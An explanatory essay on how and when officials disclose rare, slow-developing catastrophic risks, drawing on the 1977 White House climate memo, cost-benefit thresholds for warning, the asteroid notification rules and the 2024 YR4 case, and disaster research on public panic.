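# Telling the public about rare, slow-developing catastrophic risks: who is informed, when, and what is kept secret

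## What makes rare, slow-developing catastrophes hard to tell the public about?

Governments, scientists and companies sometimes learn of a possible catastrophe before the public does, when it is still unlikely or years away. They then have to decide whom to tell, when, and how much, based on weak evidence. Climate change was once a danger of this kind. On 7 July 1977 Frank Press, science adviser to US President Jimmy Carter, sent the president a short memorandum titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977). He wrote that carbon dioxide in the air was 12% above its pre-industrial level and might reach one and a half to two times that level within 60 years. This could warm the climate by 0.5 to 5°C. A rise of 5°C in 60 years would exceed the normal swing between an ice age and a warm period, and he warned that rapid change might cause large-scale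 crop failures.

Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, asked for a response "neither complacent nor panicky". He thought the evidence did not justify emergency limits on fossil fuels, but the effects would become evident only some time after 2000, when it would be too late for the world to change its energy sources quickly enough. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy chief, attached a note calling the implications "too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement", according to Impakter's *The 1977 White House Climate Memo That Should Have Changed the World*. The public did not depend on Carter for the warning, because the National Academy of Sciences was due to publish a statement within weeks, as Press knew. By October, *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup* (Bennett, 1977) was reporting the Academy panel's estimate of up to 6°C of warming over the next century or two.

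Nobody kept this secret for long. It was hard to tell the public about because the possible outcomes varied tenfold, the harm was a generation away, and the remedy would take decades.

### Terms, and four separate decisions

A low-probability risk is a harm that assessors think unlikely within the period they consider, often around 1% or a few per cent, but very large if it happens. A slow-onset risk builds over months, years or decades, so no single moment calls for a warning. Many dangers are both, but a danger can be one without the other. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) reported a "realistic possibility" that some ecosystems, such as South East Asia's coral reefs and the boreal forests, start to collapse from 2030. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 40% to just under 50%, so this risk is slow-onset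 but not low-probability. The assessment also attached "low confidence" to this judgement, which describes the quality of the evidence and does not change the probability. It was assessing a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst version of events that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for, and not making a forecast.

Disclosure means making known that a danger exists, how likely people think it is, or how it works. Officials can release any one of these without the others, so "should we tell the public?" is really several questions:

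- Whether to disclose at all.
- To whom. Under staged notification, officials tell groups in a fixed order, for example ministers, then other governments, then everyone.
- When. Some fields settle this beforehand with a notification threshold, a level of probability and severity at which named people must hear of the danger. Asteroid monitoring has one.
- In how much detail. Some true information is itself dangerous to spread, for example because it would help someone cause the harm. The usual name for this is an information hazard.

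Press answered all four without listing them. The president got the full range of temperatures, the budget office and three other agencies would help plan research, and the Academy would inform the public.

### Why this is not an emergency warning

Most people's idea of an official warning comes from emergencies, where the message tells them to do something now. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the US mobile phone alert system can send an "Imminent Threat Alert" only if people should act immediately or within the hour, the threat to life or property is severe or extreme, and the event is already under way or more than 50% likely. CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the rules, carried the same wording in February 2026. The ready-made alert texts that US regulators described in the Federal Register (2025) cover tornadoes, flash floods, snow squalls, hurricanes and similar fast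 hazards.

Press's hazard would have passed the test of severity but failed the other two. A 1% chance of disaster 15 years from now would also fail those two, however severe the disaster. Dangers like these don't trigger a public alert, so officials who want to disclose one must decide for themselves when to do so.

Warnings about these catastrophes also often lack instructions. A flood warning includes which way to go, but someone who learns of a remote danger may have nothing to do about it today. This bears on what researchers call efficacy, people's belief that something effective can be done about a danger and that they can do it.

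### When telling is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a standard way of deciding whether to act on an uncertain forecast. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user who will lose L if bad weather strikes but can avoid the loss by paying C beforehand. If the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss is p × L, so the user should pay for protection when p is above C/L. For example, if protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should pay when the chance of bad weather is above 10%. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss, though the calculation works only if someone is willing to put a number on it.

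The same reasoning applies to telling people about a danger, with one change. Telling rarely prevents the whole loss, so L gives way to B, the loss that people avoid because they were told. Telling is worth its cost when

p × B > C, or equivalently p > C/B.

Suppose that telling the public costs $20 million and that, if the disaster came, people who had been warned would avoid $4 billion of losses. The expected benefit equals the cost when the probability of disaster is 0.5% (20 million divided by 4 billion). At a probability of 1%, the expected benefit is $40 million, twice the cost. At 0.2%, it is $8 million, less than the cost, so by this reckoning officials should keep quiet.

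The low threshold leads to many false alarms, which are warnings about events that then do not happen. If officials disclose 200 separate dangers that each have a 0.5% chance of happening, on average 199 of the warnings will be false alarms. Issuing each warning would still be the right decision, but the public may not forgive officials for so many false alarms.

Both C and B are harder to estimate than the example suggests. C is usually more than the expense of announcing the warning. In the early years of AIDS, blood banks feared that donors would stay away if the public connected blood with the disease, and some did, because they mistakenly believed that giving blood was dangerous. B depends on how many people act. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate q to the forecasters' model, the chance that people act on a warning, so the expected cost after a warning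 becomes qC + (1 − q)pL. Those who ignore the warning avoid the cost of protection but stay exposed. With a fixed q, the benefit and the cost of warning therefore shrink in the same proportion, and the threshold stays at C/L.

When people don't act on a disclosure, the case for making it probably weakens more if the danger is remote, because much of the harm (alarm, lower property prices, officials' time) occurs whether or not anyone prepares. If the $4 billion assumed that everybody would act and only one in ten does, B drops to $400 million while C stays at $20 million, so the threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%.

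### What waiting buys

With a slow danger, officials can nearly always wait for better evidence before deciding whether to tell the public, an option the calculation so far leaves out. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, Regnier and Harr add this option for storms by replacing "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait". The decision-maker can choose again every six hours, as each new forecast arrives, but preparation costs more the longer it is delayed. The resulting rule is to prepare only if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting. For disclosure, that means telling the public now only if p × B − C is greater than what officials can expect to gain by deciding later.

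With the earlier figures, either telling now or waiting can be the better choice. If the probability is 1%, telling now is worth $40 million less $20 million, or $20 million. Suppose a study due next year will either raise the probability to 4% (a one-in-four chance) or rule the danger out. If officials wait, they pay for telling only in the first case, where it is worth $160 million less $20 million, or $140 million. Waiting is therefore worth a quarter of that, $35 million, which is more than telling now. But this assumes that the lost year does no harm. If it halves what people can still do to prepare, B falls to $2 billion, the value of waiting falls to $15 million, and officials should tell the public now. The two choices are worth the same if B falls to $2.5 billion.

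How long officials can wait for better evidence depends on how fast people can respond. Hurricanes illustrate this well because they have a long record. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) used historical Atlantic storm tracks to estimate the effects of deciding early. Officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must also accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year on average. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) later found that in some regions each six hours cut from the required lead time can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%. Officials can therefore wait for a better forecast if their city can evacuate quickly, but an energy system takes decades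 to replace, which was Press's argument in 1977 for planning around a hypothesis.

The science did advance during the wait in that case. In January 1970 the White House Office of Science and Technology (1970) replied to a query about carbon dioxide from Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon. The office made fun of two camps of "doom-sayers", one predicting a colder world and the other rising seas, but concluded that the possible consequences were so large that it was important to find out the truth. Seven years later, Press could say that the science had moved from speculation to "a serious hypothesis", although the range of estimated warming was still tenfold.

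Storms are a poor guide to disclosure in one respect. In Regnier and Harr's model, the decision to protect is final, since a city cannot un-evacuate. Officials who publish a weak estimate, however, can keep studying the danger and publish a better one. Waiting should therefore be less valuable for disclosure than for expensive action, except where people are likely to hold on to the first number. Arguments about slow dangers often fail to distinguish disclosure from action. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. This dilemma is a much weaker reason to withhold information than to delay action.

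### What the formula leaves out

The most basic difficulty is that p may be unknown. Regnier could estimate it by counting storm tracks, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, there is often only a subjective probability, which expresses someone's degree of belief and isn't based on an observed frequency or a tested model. If competent people put the danger anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, a threshold of 0.5% can justify silence or disclosure equally well. The threshold still helps a little, because judging whether p is above 0.5% is easier than estimating p.

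The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) warned that if the public catches a government or company withholding information, the organization loses credibility for some time, whatever its message. C/B contains no term for this loss of trust. One could add the probability of discovery multiplied by the damage, but it is hard to see how to estimate either.

Rights are even harder to fit into this kind of calculation. At a probability of 0.1%, the worked example favours silence, but the people who would bear the harm may still feel entitled to know. The National Research Council's *Problems of Risk Communication*, a chapter of the same report, observes that most people believe others have no right to subject them to unreasonable risks. US law already gave workers and communities a right to know about hazardous substances near them. The calculation can't settle whether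 any such duty to inform extends to remote dangers, which is a question for ethics and law.

### From announcement to exchange

The formula also rests on an older view of communication, in which experts hold the facts and the public receives them. The Council wrote in 1989 that an organisation's specialists usually assessed a risk, its managers decided what to do, and its staff wrote a message before outsiders heard anything. When communication failed, the wording or the audience seemed to be at fault.

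The National Research Council committee thought this diagnosis was wrong. It defined risk communication as an "interactive process" in which citizens, organisations and public bodies exchange facts and views. In practice that meant talking to the people affected before making a decision, partly because they know things the experts don't, and partly because people who think a process is unfair will doubt even a sound message. The committee also changed the measure of success from whether people are persuaded to how much better those involved understand the issue and how satisfied they are that they are adequately informed, within the limits of what anyone knows. They may still disagree, and the agency still makes the final decision.

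The committee called openness "the surest policy". It held that extreme conditions only rarely justify secrecy, and that suppressing relevant information is wrong and, in the long run, usually ineffective. The claim that suppression is ineffective deserves some caution, because the committee drew on the research of the time and its members' experience, mostly with hazards like pesticides, radon and toxic waste, where there are neighbours to meet and exposures to measure. It is less obvious how to hold a two-way exchange about something that may affect everyone in 40 years or may never happen.

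### Three sources of silence

A law, a business interest or somebody's private judgement may keep the public from hearing of a danger, and each needs a different remedy.

Governments classify information when its release could harm national security, and officials may not legally share it with people who lack clearance, even if they think the public ought to know. Governments also hold back papers on less clear grounds. The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'* reported that the British ecosystem assessment drew on expertise from the Joint Intelligence Committee, missed its planned publication date before the COP30 climate summit, and came out only after a think tank made a freedom of information request. The former Green MP Caroline Lucas wrote in The Nerve that ministers still refused to release the unredacted version.

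Companies keep information confidential to protect trade secrets and, in practice, because they fear lawsuits. After a chemical release at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 1985, the company had to decide what to make public. In such cases, the National Research Council noted, communications specialists usually advise releasing everything quickly, and lawyers almost always advise releasing as little as possible. The formula helps to explain why companies listen to the lawyers: the company bears much of C, while B goes mostly to other people. Regulators can still be given information that is kept from the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to other high-stakes industries in which regulators can check a company's information without the public seeing it.

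Individual reluctance is the hardest to spot, because nobody has forbidden anything and a freedom of information request can't uncover a warning that someone thought pointless to write. AIP's *Climate Change in the 70s* describes some climate scientists who thought warming might be the largest problem humanity would face, and others who wanted more research before expecting the worst. William Elliott accepted the threat but doubted that anyone would give up fossil fuels because of it. AIP's *Climate Change Science in the 1970s* quotes him as writing that "no amount of preaching will convince the public to lower its standard of living" for the sake of people who would be a few degrees warmer in 50 years.

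## Who is told first, and at what probability? The asteroid warning system

For asteroids, officials have settled most of the questions that Frank Press had to answer alone in 1977. Written rules specify who must be told of a possible impact, in what order, and at what probability. Most of these rules date from 2017. Astronomers first had to use the international rules for a real asteroid in January 2025, when 2024 YR4 seemed to have a 1% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032.

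### Who hears first in the United States

In 2008 Congress gave the White House science office two years to develop a policy for notifying federal agencies and emergency services of an impending asteroid threat, a provision now in the U.S. Code. NASA still had no official procedure for such notifications in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). NASA established one in Policy Directive 8740.1, *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017).

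The directive leaves the decision to the Planetary Defense Officer, who runs a small office at NASA headquarters. The officer decides whether to issue a notice by looking at the likelihood of an impact (or the predicted distance of a near miss) and the object's estimated size. The 2017 text contains no figure for either. In practice, the NASA Office of Inspector General reports, the trigger is a chance of 1% or more that an object over 10 metres across will hit the Earth. Other agencies then hear in this order:

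1. The National Security Council's director for space policy.
2. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.
3. The National Military Command Center.
4. US Strategic Command's space operations centre.
5. The State Department.
6. The Department of Homeland Security, if the impact would affect US territory.
7. US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the homeland.

Congress is told only after the White House has acknowledged the notice, which does not require approving it. The National Science and Technology Council's *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) makes clear that NASA does not need White House approval before it tells other agencies, particularly if the asteroid is only hours away. Under the directive's wording, though, a slow acknowledgment from the White House could delay the formal notice to Congress.

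The Planetary Defense Officer must also "notify and communicate with the public" about the object and the threat, "including uncertainties". The directive sets no deadline for telling the public and does not specify where this comes in the order of notifications. It does require NASA's press staff to get the planetary defence office's approval before they release anything about a possible impact, so the people who understand the orbit can veto the wording.

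The 2017 directive was due to expire in January 2022, but NASA renewed it with one set of changes. The new expiry date is 27 January 2027, according to a copy of NASA's list of directives in NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying to Erase NASA’s DEIA Directives* (2025).

### The international thresholds

Two bodies that the United Nations endorses handle the rest of the world. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, links observatories and orbit specialists. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies to work out what to do about an asteroid on a collision course, and the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs it. In 2017 the planning group adopted three thresholds, which the National Science and Technology Council sets out:

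| Step | Probability of impact | Size of object | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network warns of a possible impact | above 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| Preparations on the ground begin | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Space agencies start planning missions | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |

The American group also recommended that the United States consider launching a mission to deflect or destroy an asteroid only if the probability of impact is above 10%, the mission is much more likely to help than to make things worse, and the impact would probably kill 100 or more people in the US or cost the country more than the mission would.

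Cheap steps mostly have lower thresholds than expensive ones, as the C/B rule would suggest. But the threshold for a warning is the same for every object larger than 10 metres, so an object 12 metres across with a 1.1% chance of impact calls for a warning and one 300 metres across with a 0.9% chance doesn't. The object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 18 metres across and injured more than 1,000 people, but the American group put its economic cost at only about $33 million. A 300-metre object could do vastly more harm, so the C/B rule would give it a much lower threshold. The advantage of a single threshold is that nobody has to estimate the damage, or argue about it, before deciding whether to issue a warning.

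The Torino scale combines probability with damage. It runs from 0 (no hazard) to 10 (certain global catastrophe), and astronomers designed it for communicating with the public, as SciTechDaily's *NASA Just Doubled the Odds of an Asteroid Impact* explains. It has been in use since 1999, according to indy100's *The chance of the 'city-destroying' asteroid hitting Earth has changed again*. New asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back to 0 within days or weeks. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction, which in practice requires an object of about 50 metres or more. Under the scale, a level 3 object merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

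Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth with the background risk, the chance that some other object of similar size or larger will hit before the same date. The scale is logarithmic, and zero means the two chances are equal. The asteroid 2024 YR4, the most threatening in 20 years, scored −0.32 when its probability of impact was 2.3%, meaning it was about half as likely to hit the Earth by 2032 as an untracked object of similar size or larger.

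### 2024 YR4, from discovery to all-clear

NASA's planetary defence office asked Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review how it and its partners had dealt with the asteroid. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, drew on interviews with 36 specialists and about 900 emails. The main dates were these:

| Date | Estimated probability | What happened |
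|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | A telescope in Chile finds the asteroid, and its positions go online |
| 22 January 2025 | about 0.5% to 1% | The planetary defence office tells its superiors that a notice may soon be due |
| 27 January | 1% | Three orbit centres agree that the asteroid has crossed the threshold |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA formally notifies its own leaders, the White House and other agencies |
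| 29 January | 1.3% | NASA publishes a blog post, and the warning network notifies the UN's space office |
| 30 January | 1.3% in the notice | The UN office passes the notice to member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and the network issue the all-clear |

The order of recipients hardly mattered on the night, because the notices went out a minute apart. Kelly Fast, the acting Planetary Defense Officer, sent the notice to NASA's leaders and the federal emergency agency at 8:56 p.m. on 28 January. At 8:57 a single email went to the White House science office, another part of the president's executive office, the Space Force and the State Department. A more practical difficulty was that NASA had to identify new contacts, because Donald Trump had taken office eight days earlier. Some of these contacts had never heard of the procedure.

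NASA's blog post appeared a day before the UN office wrote to member states, and anyone who knew where to look could have followed the asteroid's positions and impact probability online since December. On 22 January, Fast had warned a superior that the asteroid might attract attention before the probability reached 1%. In 2021, the National Science and Technology Council had expected that NASA would send a formal notice only once it had validated the probability, although the public would already be able to see that astronomers had found a potential impactor. The staged order therefore determines who gets an official, checked statement, but has little effect on who can get the information.

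The International Asteroid Warning Network's statement, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave the probability of impact as 1.3% and the chance of a safe pass as almost 99%. It put the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and warned of blast damage up to 50 km from the point of impact. It also told governments that by April, when the asteroid would become too faint to see, the probability might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but was more likely to drop below 1%.

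This was the first formal notice in the network's history. At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, the network's steering committee decided to send another if the probability of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *IAWN 20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025). Governments would therefore not get a formal notice each time the figure changed, but they could count on an all-clear. The network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave them one on 24 February, when the chance of impact had fallen to 1 in 26,000.

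The most serious gap in notification was among astronomers. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while it is close. NASA's Goldstone radar in California could have observed 2024 YR4 until about 29 December. Its three operators were on holiday and didn't know the asteroid was important, and on 28 December nobody could yet be sure that it was. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that a prompt observation might have kept the asteroid's rating from ever reaching level 1. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would have had a few more days to observe it and a reasonable chance of keeping the rating below level 3. Users of NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii also heard too late.

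No automatic alert reached any of these people, because the formal rules apply only from a 1% chance of impact and cover warnings to governments. By April 2025 the network was testing such an alert on another asteroid that had briefly reached level 1. Sending an early message to a few specialists takes almost no effort and can make the later, more public warning unnecessary, so it makes sense to set their threshold far below 1%.

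### What NASA held back

On 29 January Lindley Johnson, Fast's predecessor, asked several outside organisations to keep their statements in line with NASA's website. Johnson thought it was too early to publish maps of the impact corridor, the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid would land if it hit, because the estimated corridor still had large errors and the probability of impact would probably soon drop. The planetary defence office also objected that such a map leaves out the much wider region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. People who saw their city in the corridor could easily forget that the asteroid had a 98.7% chance of missing the Earth.

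NASA withheld the precise corridor where the asteroid might hit, but the International Asteroid Warning Network's notice listed the regions along it: the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. People in any one country could learn very little about their own danger from such a long list, but it gave their governments a reason to keep watching.

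The office also decided not to publicise studies of how to deflect the asteroid or what damage it might do. Specialists at NASA and elsewhere had started these studies informally in January, when the probability of impact was still low and likely to change. The space agencies' planning group postponed formal mission planning, even though the asteroid, estimated at around 60 metres, had met the threshold for it. The thresholds are only guidance, and the group thought it could wait for the last observations in April or May without losing much time.

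The delay did no harm because the danger went away, but it might have if the danger had remained. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, later led a study of possible missions and found that a spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025 and reached the asteroid in February 2027, but that nobody can currently build one so fast. The National Science and Technology Council had estimated that even a well-defined design would take at least three years to prepare. Barbee told Borzych that speed would have helped if a large object had faded from view with a 10% chance of impact. The same 1% threshold thus led to a notice within about a day but no mission planning. Governments may find it easier to follow a threshold for informing people than one for starting expensive work.

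### Openness, approvals and a redrawn map

Borzych judged the public side of the episode "generally a public relations success", and credited the free flow of information and the accuracy of what NASA and ESA published. ESA had advised its European partners to share known facts openly, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Trying to agree on a common account delayed information by a few days at most.

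Some of that delay came from inside NASA. Staff could share raw data freely, but anything they summarised for a NASA website needed approval from higher up, even if the agency's orbit centre had already posted the numbers. ESA published more, somewhat earlier, and a few news outlets got the impression that NASA wasn't engaged. The orbit centre has suggested approving some basic facts in advance, such as the current probability, the estimated size, the Torino level and the dates when telescopes can observe the object. This seems sensible, since none of these facts would be secret and the need for them is predictable.

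The worst press error concerned the corridor. An amateur posted a map that was based on correct data and fairly accurate at the time. A newspaper then redrew the corridor so that it crossed several countries that weren't on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake. This arguably supports Johnson's caution, because it shows how such maps can be distorted once they circulate. It also suggests that withholding an official map doesn't keep maps out of the news when the data are public. An official map would have given editors something to check against, although it might have made the corridor look more certain than it was.

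The verdict of success calls for some caution because Borzych worked in the office under review, at the request of its current and former heads, and judged the outcome mainly by press coverage. Nobody seems to have measured what the public understood or believed. One reader commented under SciTechDaily's article that NASA more than likely knew exactly where the asteroid would land and was keeping quiet to avoid a panic.

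### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Journalists often asked why the probability of impact kept changing. It mostly rose from late January to 18 February, which made the danger seem to be growing. Simple arithmetic shows why the probability can rise even when an asteroid is going to miss.

The following is a simplification. Suppose astronomers know that on the day of the encounter the asteroid will be somewhere in a band 1,000,000 km long, with every position equally likely. The Earth, which is 12,742 km wide, lies in the band. The chance of impact is the share of the band that the Earth takes up:

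12,742 / 1,000,000 = 1.3%.

Better observations now shrink the band to 400,000 km. Because the new band is 40% as long as the old one, there is a 40% chance that the Earth is still inside it. If so, the Earth takes up a larger share, and the chance of impact is

12,742 / 400,000 = 3.2%.

There is a 60% chance that the Earth is now outside the band, in which case the probability drops to zero. The average of the two results is the figure the astronomers started with:

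0.4 × 3.2% + 0.6 × 0% = 1.3%.

The impact probability astronomers give today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give after new data arrive. If they expected the new data to raise the probability on average, they would already have reason to give a higher number.

The band then shrinks again, to 100,000 km. If the Earth was inside the 400,000 km band, it has a one-in-four chance of still being inside, which would raise the probability of impact to 12.7%. Out of 1,000 asteroids that start at 1.3%, about 400 would rise to 3.2%, about 100 of those would rise to 12.7%, and about 13 would hit. So about 387 of the 1,000 would look more dangerous for a while and then miss.

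Real cases are less simple than the example because positions in the middle of the band are usually more likely than those at the ends, and observations arrive night by night, so the impact probability drifts up and down before it collapses. But 2024 YR4 behaved much like the example. Its probability rose from 1.3% to 3.1% in three weeks, then fell to almost nothing within a week. The increase was real information, so it was reasonable to worry more at 3.1% than at 1.3%. But it would have been a mistake to expect the next figure to be higher just because the previous ones had risen.

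Astronomers can calculate these possible paths in advance. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who computes orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, simulated future observations and estimated a 70% chance that the probability would rise above 1%. By the averaging rule, that forecast is consistent only with a current estimate of at least 0.7% (70% of 1%). The three orbit centres' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 0.99% shortly before the threshold was reached, so the forecast was at the upper end of what they could support. The forecasts still gave Fast time to prepare NASA's leaders for a notice. They could also prepare the public, because people who have heard beforehand that the figure will probably rise and then vanish have less reason to think that something has gone wrong when it does.

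The observations that ruled out an impact on Earth left a chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same day in 2032, and by June 2025 that chance had risen to 4.3%. Most people expected to wait until 2028 for an answer. But ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* recounts that astronomers found two short opportunities to see the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. On 5 March NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon's surface by 21,200 km. NASA explained that the asteroid's orbit hadn't changed and only the precision of the measurements had improved. No warning threshold applied to the lunar risk, because neither NASA's planetary defence office nor the warning network has instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, even though one could affect nearby spacecraft.

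There will probably be more such cases. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) notes that objects of this kind are common and soon become too faint for telescopes on the ground. Two new observatories, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope, should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments. The specialists Borzych interviewed estimated that new level 1 asteroids would appear anywhere from several times a year to once a month, though the same telescopes may rule many of them out quickly. Most of the resulting notices will be false alarms. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that in May 2025 one full-time civil servant was overseeing the American office that has to explain them.

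### Why asteroids are easy to disclose

Few other catastrophes would allow a warning system this open. Observatories and amateurs around the world send their measurements to a public database. One of the first confirmations of 2024 YR4 came from an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26 cm telescope. A government could not keep an asteroid secret without silencing people over whom it has no authority, so officials can concentrate on explaining the danger.

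The probability also comes from a calculation. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position, apply the laws of gravity and count how many of its possible orbits hit the Earth. They can get the data wrong, and they have to decide how much weight each observation deserves. But because they calculate the probability, people can agree on whether it has crossed a fixed threshold of 1%, which is much harder for a risk such as advanced AI, where much of the estimate is personal judgement.

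NASA's centre, ESA's centre and a third group in Italy each calculate the probability of impact with their own methods. At the peak, their estimates were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, respectively, and the differences were too small to change how any reader would have acted. In January the three agreed to check each other's data but keep their methods separate, so agreement between their estimates was evidence that the estimates were sound. The arrangement also kept the system running when wildfires closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced most of NASA's orbit analysts to evacuate.

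Finally, no one controls an asteroid. Publishing its orbit doesn't help anyone cause an impact, and the orbit won't change in response. NASA hesitated to release information only when people might misread it. Officials who deal with nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens also have to consider how hostile readers might use what they publish.

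## Do people panic when they are told?

Officials have often kept quiet to avoid a panic, though the reader who suspected NASA of doing so about an asteroid offered no evidence. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was. They were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern", as the sociologist Lee Clarke recounts in *Panic* (2002). Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

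If people panic at bad news, the harm belongs in C, the cost of telling them, and could outweigh the benefit. How much harm to allow for depends on how often people panic and on how "panic" is defined.

### What disaster researchers mean by panic

People often say they panicked when they mean they were very frightened, but disaster researchers usually mean something narrower. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) sorts the definitions into two groups. In the older group, panic is extreme and groundless fear. In the other, it is flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, like parents who abandon small children to save themselves. This kind of flight requires some hope of escape, so sailors trapped in a sunken submarine don't panic in this sense.

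By these definitions, office workers who are terrified by a real fire but walk downstairs in single file aren't panicking. Neither are people who run from a collapsing building, because running is sensible.

Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, whose researchers spent five decades studying floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and other disasters. He told Clarke that he would struggle to cite more than "a very few marginal instances" of panic from nearly 700 field studies. Mawson (2005) similarly concluded that mass panic is uncommon in combat, air raids and fires, and that people mostly help each other.

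Norris Johnson studied the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. He found that the roughly 1,200 people in the main room mostly filed out calmly. Some pushed or jumped over tables, but only once smoke and fire had entered the room. Clarke thinks more people in the room would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner.

A fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island in 2003 killed 100 of the 465 people in the building. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, reports that the bodies showed no signs of the blows one would expect if people had fought each other to get out. People who came in larger groups were more likely to die (a correlation of 0.86), probably because they stayed to look for each other.

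These people were already in danger, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of how people react to being told. A closer test came when a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident that had sent radioactive clouds over the south of the country. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the population and found that less than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, less than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. Reports of an American panic over a radio play about a Martian invasion also seem exaggerated. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of listeners believed the story at all, and that the accounts of people fleeing came from newspapers, not the survey that scholars usually cite.

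### How far the finding reaches

The Swedish survey mainly shows how people react to a broadcast they don't believe, and the rest of the evidence is also limited. Clarke admits that nobody has statistical proof that panic is rare, because nobody has surveyed all disasters. The 700 field studies aren't a random sample. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* notes that researchers did most of this fieldwork in the United States, and advises caution about applying the findings elsewhere.

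There are exceptions. In 1974 a researcher, D. D. Smith, happened to be at the Tower of London when a bomb went off in a room with 80 people. By Smith's count, 20 panicked and another 20 acted in a confused way. American investigators who studied the bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War found little chaos, but recorded some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

Some engineers reject the narrow definition of panic. Ma, Wang and Larrañaga (2011), in *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters*, define it as "disorganization due to fear" and find it in all the major crowd disasters. The two views conflict little. Selfish, reckless flight seems to be rare, but frightened crowds can still become disorderly, and people can die as a result.

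The main limitation of this research for remote dangers is that nearly all of it concerns sudden, local disasters. Quarantelli's conditions for flight are an immediate threat and a chance of escape. An asteroid that might arrive in eight years meets neither, so a stampede seems even less likely than in a burning nightclub. This is an inference, though, because the field studies weren't designed to capture what people do when they have months to think, talk, sell their houses or buy supplies.

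### When officials are the ones who panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) shifted the usual question about panic from the public to the people in charge. They proposed that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves.

Fear of panic affected preparations for the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail because of the way they stored dates. As the date approached, John Koskinen, who led the US government's effort, began to worry less about the machines than about public overreaction. Officials may have caused the disorder they feared at a football match in Ghana in 2001, where 130 people died in what the press called a stampede. According to Clarke, police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked. Reason's *The Swine Flu Panic That Wasn't* (2009) reports a milder official overreaction during the 2009 outbreak, when zookeepers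 in Kabul quarantined Afghanistan's only pig.

When officials withhold warnings for fear of panic, the public can lose time to prepare. *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column on risk communication, carries a later note alleging that officials and experts who knew the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 might be coming gave no warning because they were afraid of panic. The note appeared less than two weeks after the disaster, before there was time for a proper inquiry.

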